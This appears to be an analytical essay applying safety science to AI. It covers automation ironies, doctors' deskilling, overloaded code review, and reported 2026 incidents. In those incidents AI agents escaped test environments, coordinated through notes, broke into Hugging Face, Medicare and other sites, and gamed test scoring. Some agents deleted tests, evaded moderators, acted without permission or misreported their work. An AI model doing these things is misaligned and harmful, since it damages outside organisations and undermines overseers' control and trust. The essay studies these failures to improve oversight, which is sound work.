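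A trial in hospitals would be feasible, because medical care harms between 3% and 16% of patients there, according to Birkeli and colleagues. Suppose the true rate is 10%, and a trial tests whether a programme can reduce it to 8%. If patients' outcomes were independent, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group. But patients in the same hospital share its staff and problems, so 200 patients from one hospital provide less information than one patient from each of 200 hospitals. If hospitals' true rates typically differ from the average by about 3 percentage points, a trial that reviewed 200 records from each hospital would need about 48 hospitals in each group.

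With 96 hospitals, the trial could test rules and support for adaptation at the same time. It would randomly assign the hospitals to four groups of 24.

| | No new rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings on other subjects | Carry on as before | Introduce standard procedures for drug errors, infections and patients who are getting worse |
| Meetings about everyday work | Study how staff adapt in these three areas, and support or change what they do | Introduce the same procedures, and let staff adapt them within stated limits |

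Researchers would estimate the effect of the rules by comparing the 48 hospitals in the right-hand column with the 48 in the left, and the effect of supporting adaptation by comparing the bottom row with the top. Every hospital would hold meetings of the same length, because half an hour together might help regardless of what staff discussed.

The bottom right-hand group would show whether rules work better when staff can adapt them. Detecting that extra benefit would take about four times as many hospitals as detecting a main effect of the same size. With 96 hospitals, the trial could detect the benefit only if it were large.

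The main outcome should be harm found in patients' records by trained reviewers who don't know which group a hospital is in. There is some precedent for this approach. *Implementation of an in situ simulation-based training* (Michel, Bui-Xuan and colleagues, 2022) describes a planned French trial that randomises clusters and uses adverse events as its outcome. At 20 minutes a record, reviewing 19,200 records would take about 6,400 hours, or four years' work for one person. Reviewing the same number from the year before the trial would double the time but help correct for differences between hospitals.

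All the hospitals should start at the same time. It is easier to persuade hospitals to join a stepped-wedge trial, since they all eventually get the programme, but a background trend like the one in England is more likely to distort the results. A stepped-wedge trial also depends on hospitals starting in a randomly assigned order, which the Dutch wards could not do during the pandemic.

The researchers should publish in advance what they would conclude from each result. If support for adaptation changed harm by no more than 5% in either direction, hospitals could still hold the meetings because staff liked them, but they should stop describing them as a way to protect patients. If harm fell by a fifth in the bottom row and hardly at all in the right-hand column, Leveson's supporters would have to explain why well-designed procedures had reduced harm less than meetings about everyday work.

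## Who adapts when AI does part of the work?

When a hospital or a software company gives part of its work to AI, people still have to deal with whatever the AI gets wrong. These people, the sharp end of the AI system, include doctors and clerks who use its output, engineers who review its code or are on call when it breaks, and staff who test it before release. Arrangements differ, but they can typically see and stop the following.

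| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor using AI advice | The patient, and whether the advice seems to fit | The use of that advice for this patient |
| Clerk handling claims | One file, and sometimes the claimant | One decision, if the rules let clerks overrule the AI |
| Code reviewer | A change to a program before it takes effect | That change |
| On-call engineer | Crashes, errors and delays for all users | The whole service |
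| Evaluation staff | How a model behaves in tests | Usually nothing directly, because managers decide on the release |

The nurse on the ward could both see the pump's old rate and change it. With an AI system, the person who can see an error is often not the person who can stop the system. The on-call engineer can switch off the service, but nothing on the engineer's screen looks unusual when a diagnosis is wrong, because it arrives as quickly as a right one. A doctor may notice the wrong diagnosis, but sees only a few patients. Suppose the AI is wrong about 1 in 200 patients with a certain condition, and 500 doctors each see 20 such patients a year. The AI will make about 50 mistakes a year, but each doctor will see an average of one every ten years.

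Somebody therefore has to collect the doctors' reports. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) adds that noticing a problem helps little if nobody has the authority to pause the system. Doctors also miss some of the AI's mistakes. In an experiment described by Liu and colleagues, doctors read chest X-rays less accurately after getting wrong advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

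### Ironies of automation

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, explains why people may struggle to correct a machine that is usually right. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people who only watch get out of practice, and a takeover usually needs more skill than normal operation because something has already gone wrong.

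Operators of an automated plant also know less about what it is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that. Even motivated people can watch a display closely for only about half an hour when little happens on it. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to tell whether one of its decisions is right.

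Better automation gives operators even less practice. Suppose ten operators at a plant share 100 manual takeovers a year, so that each gets ten. If improved automation reduces the total to two, each operator will get one every five years on average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The plant may still be safer with automation, even if its operators are out of practice. Suppose that before automation, well-practised operators handled 100 takeovers a year and failed in one of them. With only two takeovers a year, out-of-practice operators could fail in one out of five and the plant would still average 0.4 failures a year. This comparison slightly favours automation, because the two remaining takeovers are probably the hardest.

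Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly every shift, or giving them a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so the training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to "provide intelligence". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to procedures and training, which would rarely work if people didn't vary what they do.

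### Do doctors lose skill?

Researchers have tested for skill loss in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%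 (confidence interval 11% to 47%).

This looks like Bainbridge's irony, but lack of practice probably wasn't the cause, because the doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the AI and were less focused without it.

Something other than AI may also have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than the rate without it a few months before, though chance could explain the difference. Most of the fall in unaided detection came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway. The 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2%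 to 22.4%, which chance could explain.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

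| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. Their rate without AI, adjusted for differences between patients, was almost the same at the end as at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians no longer had it at all, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer have AI at all. For experienced doctors, a fall of 11% to 24% in the odds of detection would also fit both studies' confidence intervals. A hospital that uses AI on most days is more like the Polish centres, so it should check how well its doctors perform when the AI is off.

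### More code than people can review

In software companies, having too much to review is a bigger problem than reviewers losing skill. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague is supposed to check before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. AI wrote almost none of the company's new pull requests at the start of 2024, but about 90% by April 2026.

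The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. At least one human reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, while about half still got an approval with no comment.

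These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. If unreviewed pull requests went from 11% to 32% of a total that was 3.1 times as large, there were about nine times as many of them. The number of pull requests that drew a comment also rose by about two thirds, so reviewers as a group were doing more than before. The company was close to saturation, and it coped by letting more pull requests skip review.

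It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. A program can also carry a latent condition for years. Bainbridge's problem could recur too, because reviewers who look at less code may learn less about the system they will one day have to repair.

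Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use, and it then fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review, and that developers who knew the code least got approval fastest.

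He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody has read. Skipping review would then be a deliberate choice rather than a habit that formed under pressure. Otherwise reviewers will decide one approval at a time, probably when they are tired.

### The competence shadow

AI may also affect how well people look for hazards. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes an engineer who checks a hazard analysis drafted by AI. The draft steers the engineer towards the kinds of hazard it already lists, and checking it leaves less time to look for others. The engineer may doubt a hazard that the AI didn't mention, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique calls the resulting narrowing of thought the *competence shadow*.

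The paper gives an example in which the engineer would find 85% of the hazards alone and the AI would find 65%. The four effects multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10, so the engineer who starts from the draft finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they find

65% + 35% × 8.6% ≈ 68%,

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 90%.

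These percentages are based on values that Siddique says are illustrative and have never been measured in safety work. The theorems follow from the assumptions, some of which are doubtful. For example, the 0.3 means that an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards finds 30% as many, although people usually find the obvious ones early. One worked result also seems wrong. Siddique says that starting from the AI's draft does no harm if the AI alone finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 84%.

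Siddique does cite real data from other studies. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4, now an old model, produced for an analysis using Leveson's STPA. In another, a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This shows that AI can mislead skilled people, but not that safety engineers think of fewer hazards after reading an AI's draft.

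Researchers could test this with a simple trial in which they give engineers the same design, decide at random who sees the AI's draft first, and count the serious hazards each engineer finds. Until such a trial is done, having engineers list the hazards they see before they open the draft seems a sensible precaution. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with 199 people in which designs that made users think harder about AI advice reduced overreliance, though people liked those designs less.

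### Can AI agents do the adapting?

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People still do much of the adapting when agents work. In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention (*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The agents' success rate therefore depends partly on the people who intervene.

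The figure doesn't show how much the people contributed. Suppose 55 of 100 successful tasks had an intervention. If every intervention was essential, the agents would have completed only 45 tasks alone, but if the interventions only saved time, the agents might have completed all 100. OpenAI could find out by withholding help from a random sample of tasks where failure would be harmless. Without such a test, a manager who looks only at completed tasks might remove people the agents depend on.

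Agents do get round some obstacles by themselves. Suppose an agent has to make all of a program's tests pass, and one fails because it is out of date. The agent could correct the test, as a good programmer would, or delete it. Both look like a nurse's workaround, but deleting the test removes a defence.

The nurses who stamped "STOP" on a paper chart shared their managers' goal of protecting patients. Developers train agents partly by rewarding measurable results, such as passing tests, and an agent can produce those results in ways the developers didn't want. But some nurses used workarounds to avoid looking incompetent, so the contrast isn't complete.

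METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026. It estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, and its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how it scored cheating that METR didn't consider the figures robust. Airline auditors have a similar difficulty with pilots' sensible departures from procedure. It would help to publish an AI agent's score twice, once counting cheating as success and once as failure. A company could then see from a large gap that much of the agent's apparent ability comes from breaking rules.

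A good workaround also depends on knowing who relies on the step being skipped. An experienced nurse usually knows which drugs are dangerous and whether a colleague will check the dose later, while an agent may have no information about why a test exists. But people get this wrong too. The Scottish doctors didn't realise how much hospitals needed the measurements they left out. An agent can also read far more of a program's code than a programmer has time for.

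Managers can ask a nurse to explain a shortcut, and they can discipline a reckless nurse. They can't hold an AI agent responsible in the same way, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Debono and colleagues had to watch nurses on 91 shifts to see their workarounds. With an agent, a company can record every command it runs, but the records help only if somebody has time to read them.

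The largest difference between people and AI agents may be that a company can run thousands of copies of one agent. Suppose that, in some rare situation, each of 1,000 nurses has a 1% chance of taking a dangerous shortcut. If they decide independently, about ten will take it. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a model are working, and there is a 1% chance that the model has learned the same shortcut. Probably none will take it, but there is a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is still ten, but few hospitals or companies are prepared for 1,000 at once. On the other hand, developers who find the fault can correct it in every copy.

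Shared mistakes also weaken automated review. Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 1 change in 100. If an independent reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those errors, 1 change in 1,000 gets through with an error. A reviewer built on the same model may miss half of them because it has the same blind spots, and then 1 change in 200 gets through with an error.

For now, companies can let agents improvise where the result is easy to undo, such as in a separate copy of a program, and require a person's approval before an agent deletes a test or changes a live system. These limits have to hold even when an agent tries to get round them, as some agents managed to do in the incidents of 2026.

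### Could AI add adaptive capacity?

The best argument that AI can add adaptive capacity is that it helps inexperienced people do difficult work sooner. Liu and colleagues describe a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

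Colonoscopy fits this pattern fairly well. In Norway, only inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a trial in which doctors experienced in examining patients with an inherited cancer risk found no more adenomas with AI. But the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports that at 139 American veterans' facilities, having AI available was associated with 22% higher odds of finding an adenoma.

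AI may also prevent some cancers. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a study that compared matched patients from before and after AI came into use. Fewer of the later patients developed cancer in the three years after their examination, but other things may also have improved between the two periods. The study recorded adenomas in only 3.6% of patients with AI and 1.8% before it, far below the rates in Poland, so most adenomas were probably missing from its records.

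All of this evidence is about ordinary work, but adaptive capacity is for handling surprises. Faster work creates a reserve only if managers leave some of the saved time unused. A team of 15 support workers who each become 15% more productive can do the same work with 13 people. If the other two stay, the team has more capacity to deal with unexpected problems. If managers cut those two jobs, the reserve is no larger, and 13 people will have to do the work of 15 when the AI fails. The company that He and colleagues studied used the gain to produce more code, and its reviewers ended up with twice the load.

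Liu and colleagues recommend rehearsing for periods when the AI is unavailable or gives poor answers, and sometimes having less experienced staff work without it. This reduces output somewhat, but people get the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed. Managers also learn how much the team could still do if the AI stopped working.

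## What do the AI incidents of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing broke into other organisations' computer systems without the companies intending it. Companies, journalists and outside investigators have published enough about three cases to check whether explanations developed for hospitals and power plants also fit AI laboratories. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic thought had no internet connection. An OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

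### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' usual safeguards to see what they could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. But all the agents fetched software packages from an internal server, and over several months agents learned to misuse it. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives most of the dates.

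| Date | What agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other on the server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the notes and internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the server | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
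| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruder and cut off its access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
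| 19–21 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be persistent and to work with other agents. During training, the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting round obstacles in ways its developers hadn't intended, and it did so more often as training went on.

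Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

The two reports explain the agents' behavior differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because they wrongly expected it to disqualify a shortcut they had already found. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers would do little to prevent this behavior.

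After the break-in, OpenAI stopped using ExploitGym, removed the server from its research environment and shut down the main model. It also restricted internet access and expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and tests. Staff now receive severe alerts at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

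OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so it is an easy test for the monitors. A harder test would be to plant unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in ordinary runs, then publish how many cases the monitors catch and how many false alerts they raise.

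### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

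In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment.

One fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it continued after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's security system removed it. An unreleased research model compromised a third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

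Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The open connection was certainly an operational failure, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, but warns against concluding much from this. If just one of the three models was going to stop, there was a one in three chance of it being the newest by luck alone.

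Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate understates the danger if most of the runs had no working connection, and Anthropic doesn't say how many had one. If only 600 did, for example, the rate among those runs would be 1 in 100.

The open connection at Irregular also affected OpenAI. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which its model exploited a real website because the test's fictional target had the same name. The two companies were competitors but used the same contractor, so one mistake could weaken safety at both.

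Anthropic promised closer monitoring of test records, stricter checks on its contractors and a review by METR. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described further changes.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

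The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal also had a security weakness, which Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, confirmed only in September. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

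The news reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last 9 to pass on the report.

Services Australia already had a record of slow reporting. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, after learning of a breach, the agency took 50 or more days to report it to the information commissioner in 117 of 165 cases. Those delays began once the agency knew about a breach, so they don't explain why it took so long to see the email.

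At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company has since begun giving immediate notice of breaches and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

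### Weaknesses, feedback and pressure

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This explanation is close to Reason's account of latent conditions. But agents had been getting stuck on impossible tasks and leaving each other notes since May. By July the combination was no longer rare, and the break-in differed from earlier cases in how far the agents got.

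Reason's model also needs adjusting, because these agents searched for a way through, whereas holes in a hospital's defences line up by chance. Four independent defences that each fail one time in ten will all fail once in 10,000 tries on average. If 10,000 agents each try once, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agents can also share what works, and each way through stays open, they can get through the defences one at a time, which takes about ten tries per defence, or 40 in all.

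OpenAI now recommends several independent controls. These will help much more if someone notices when agents get past one control and closes the gap before they get past the next. OpenAI closed one gap when it rebuilt the server, but agents reached the internet again less than two days after the new server came online.

Leveson's emphasis on feedback helps explain why OpenAI didn't do more. An internal team had seen the agents' notes in May, and responders found them again on 27 June. Yet when the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. The repair dealt with the server's security but apparently not with why agents kept using it to communicate.

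Anthropic's incidents fit Leveson's model even better. Anthropic and Irregular both wrongly thought the test environment was isolated, and neither checked it carefully enough. The models started from the same mistake because Anthropic had told them in their instructions that the environment was isolated. Everyone was relying on isolation that didn't exist, so nobody had to defeat a defence.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warnings and failing to act on them. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Hindsight is a fair defence for part of this, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so on-call staff may have seen many similar alerts that came to nothing. OpenAI hasn't published the number of such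 alerts.

That defence is weaker for what happened next. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and they would probably have lost little by stopping one test run. By 5 July they also knew that agents had taken control of the server, but the tests restarted two days later.

Rasmussen would suspect pressure to keep working. The quick restart is consistent with that, but neither report describes what managers told staff about deadlines, so it remains a guess. The evidence about the agents is better. The longer they could work on a task, the more likely they were to join the message board, and training had rewarded some of their shortcuts. This resembles the normalisation of deviance, except that nobody had judged each step acceptable. OpenAI measured the increase only afterwards. It could track how often agents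 join the board during training, and decide beforehand how large an increase should stop a run.

### Who caught the problem

| Case | First to notice | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | About 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |

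Hugging Face's staff detected and contained the attack, as Cook would hope. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Their evidence helped OpenAI recognise that its agents were responsible. But Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so companies can't count on victims to raise the alarm.

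In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during tests. OpenAI says the institute wanted conditions closer to those of a real attack. During the tests, an open-source maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared program, rejected malicious code. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Anthropic model the institute tested also used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security).

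The maintainer who rejected the code is a good example of someone at the sharp end preventing harm. But the maintainer presumably didn't know a test was under way, and a government laboratory shouldn't need a stranger to catch its mistakes. One rejection is also little evidence of how often maintainers catch such code. The institute could publish how many malicious changes agents submitted in all its runs and how many of them were accepted.

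People who notice a problem can't always stop it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, but an agent pointed the others to a backup page, according to Fortune (2026). The posts stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI came to the site.

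### Were the pauses sacrifice decisions?

Both companies gave up some work after the incidents. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests before it had confirmed any break-ins. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions a temporary halt in training. According to Anthropic's August post, the halt covered only its riskier training environments and lasted several weeks.

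OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August to strengthen security. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents from the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

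Most of these pauses came after agents had broken into something, so they were at least partly repairs. Anthropic stopped on suspicion, which looks more like a sacrifice made to keep a margin of safety, although OpenAI's announcement two days earlier had made that suspicion much easier to act on.

The shelved release is another good candidate, because OpenAI acted on test results before customers had the model. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, and OpenAI was under political pressure by then. It might have shelved the model even if it cared only about sales and reputation.

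Internal records could help settle this. They might show that OpenAI had set a limit for such behaviour before the tests, expected the release to make money anyway, and held it back because the model exceeded the limit. For the training pauses, it would matter whether work resumed because new tests showed that the safeguards held or because a deadline was approaching. It would also matter how the company used the computers during the pauses, because it gave up very little if it used them to train another model with the same weaknesses.

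Some pauses should turn out to have been unnecessary, because a company that never stops a harmless run is probably stopping dangerous ones too late. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes it easier to stop a run early, because staff no longer have to prove that the run is dangerous. But if the monitors send 20 false alerts a week and staff can dismiss only 16 in time, the other four will interrupt harmless work, and staff may start dismissing alerts too readily to avoid this. Many dismissals just before the 30-minute deadline would be a warning sign.

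### What company reports leave out

The three cases are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because the companies decided what to investigate and what to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident until outside researchers described it in September. It said there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had reached further sites.

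METR's investigation was more independent, but OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and that they can't rule out deception. They also say they were aware of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

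The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident, so outsiders know more about the agents' reasoning than about the reasoning of the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet reconstruct that decision as the staff saw it at the time. METR has proposed a fuller kind of investigation that would look for root causes in training, and The Decoder reports that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would also need to include interviews with the staff.

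The companies wrote their reports knowing how events had turned out, and they revised some early statements as they learned more. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are fine if companies date and explain them. Dated versions also preserve what people believed before they learned more, which an investigator needs to guard against hindsight.

Very little is publicly known about ordinary days at AI laboratories. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many alerts its staff dealt with in June, how often they let a run continue and no harm followed, or how many dangerous runs they stopped. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the decision of 27 June was an unusual lapse or what staff did every week. An AI company could borrow the airlines' method of cockpit observation. It would let outside observers sit with its on-call staff for a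 few randomly chosen weeks, promise not to punish anyone for what the observers saw, and publish how many alerts staff handled, what they decided, and how often harm followed.

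## How can an AI system be shown to be safe if safety depends on how it is used?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to manage its beds. The agent can read and change the booking system, for example by reserving a bed, moving a patient to another ward or releasing an unneeded bed. Before buying it, the hospital tests the model on 1,000 of last year's bed decisions, and the model gets 999 right.

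The hospital has tested the agent as a component. In real use, the agent will depend on what busy nurses type into the booking system, which the test didn't measure. If 2% of those entries are out of date, and the agent goes wrong whenever it relies on one, about 2.1% of its decisions will be wrong, including the model's own errors. A model with a tenth as many errors of its own would only reduce that to 2.0%. Whether a wrong decision hurts anyone also depends on whether a nurse notices in time and can overrule the agent, which the test didn't measure either.

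### Testing the model and testing the system

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers routinely confuse the two kinds of test. (AUC is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another.) They accept that a model should do well on tests of accuracy, fairness and alignment, but say that these measure properties of a component and can't establish safety on their own.

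One example is an American model that chose which patients should get extra care. It used patients' health care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but didn't see that their choice of measure would cause it. The model could have predicted costs perfectly and still been biased in this way.

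However, a test that compared the same model's scores with how ill the patients were would have found the problem. Testing a model can therefore be useful, but somebody has to know what the model is for before they can choose the right test.

Their other case is the Uber test car that killed a woman crossing a road with a bicycle in 2018. The automated system failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues say the driver was a poor backup because people who only watch a machine become complacent, as Bainbridge warned. They use Madeleine Elish's term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. Their account of the driver seems right, but the object-recognition component also failed, and a better one might have saved the woman's life.

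Kroll and colleagues go further and reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such. This is hard to defend after the events of 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved after internal tests. The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

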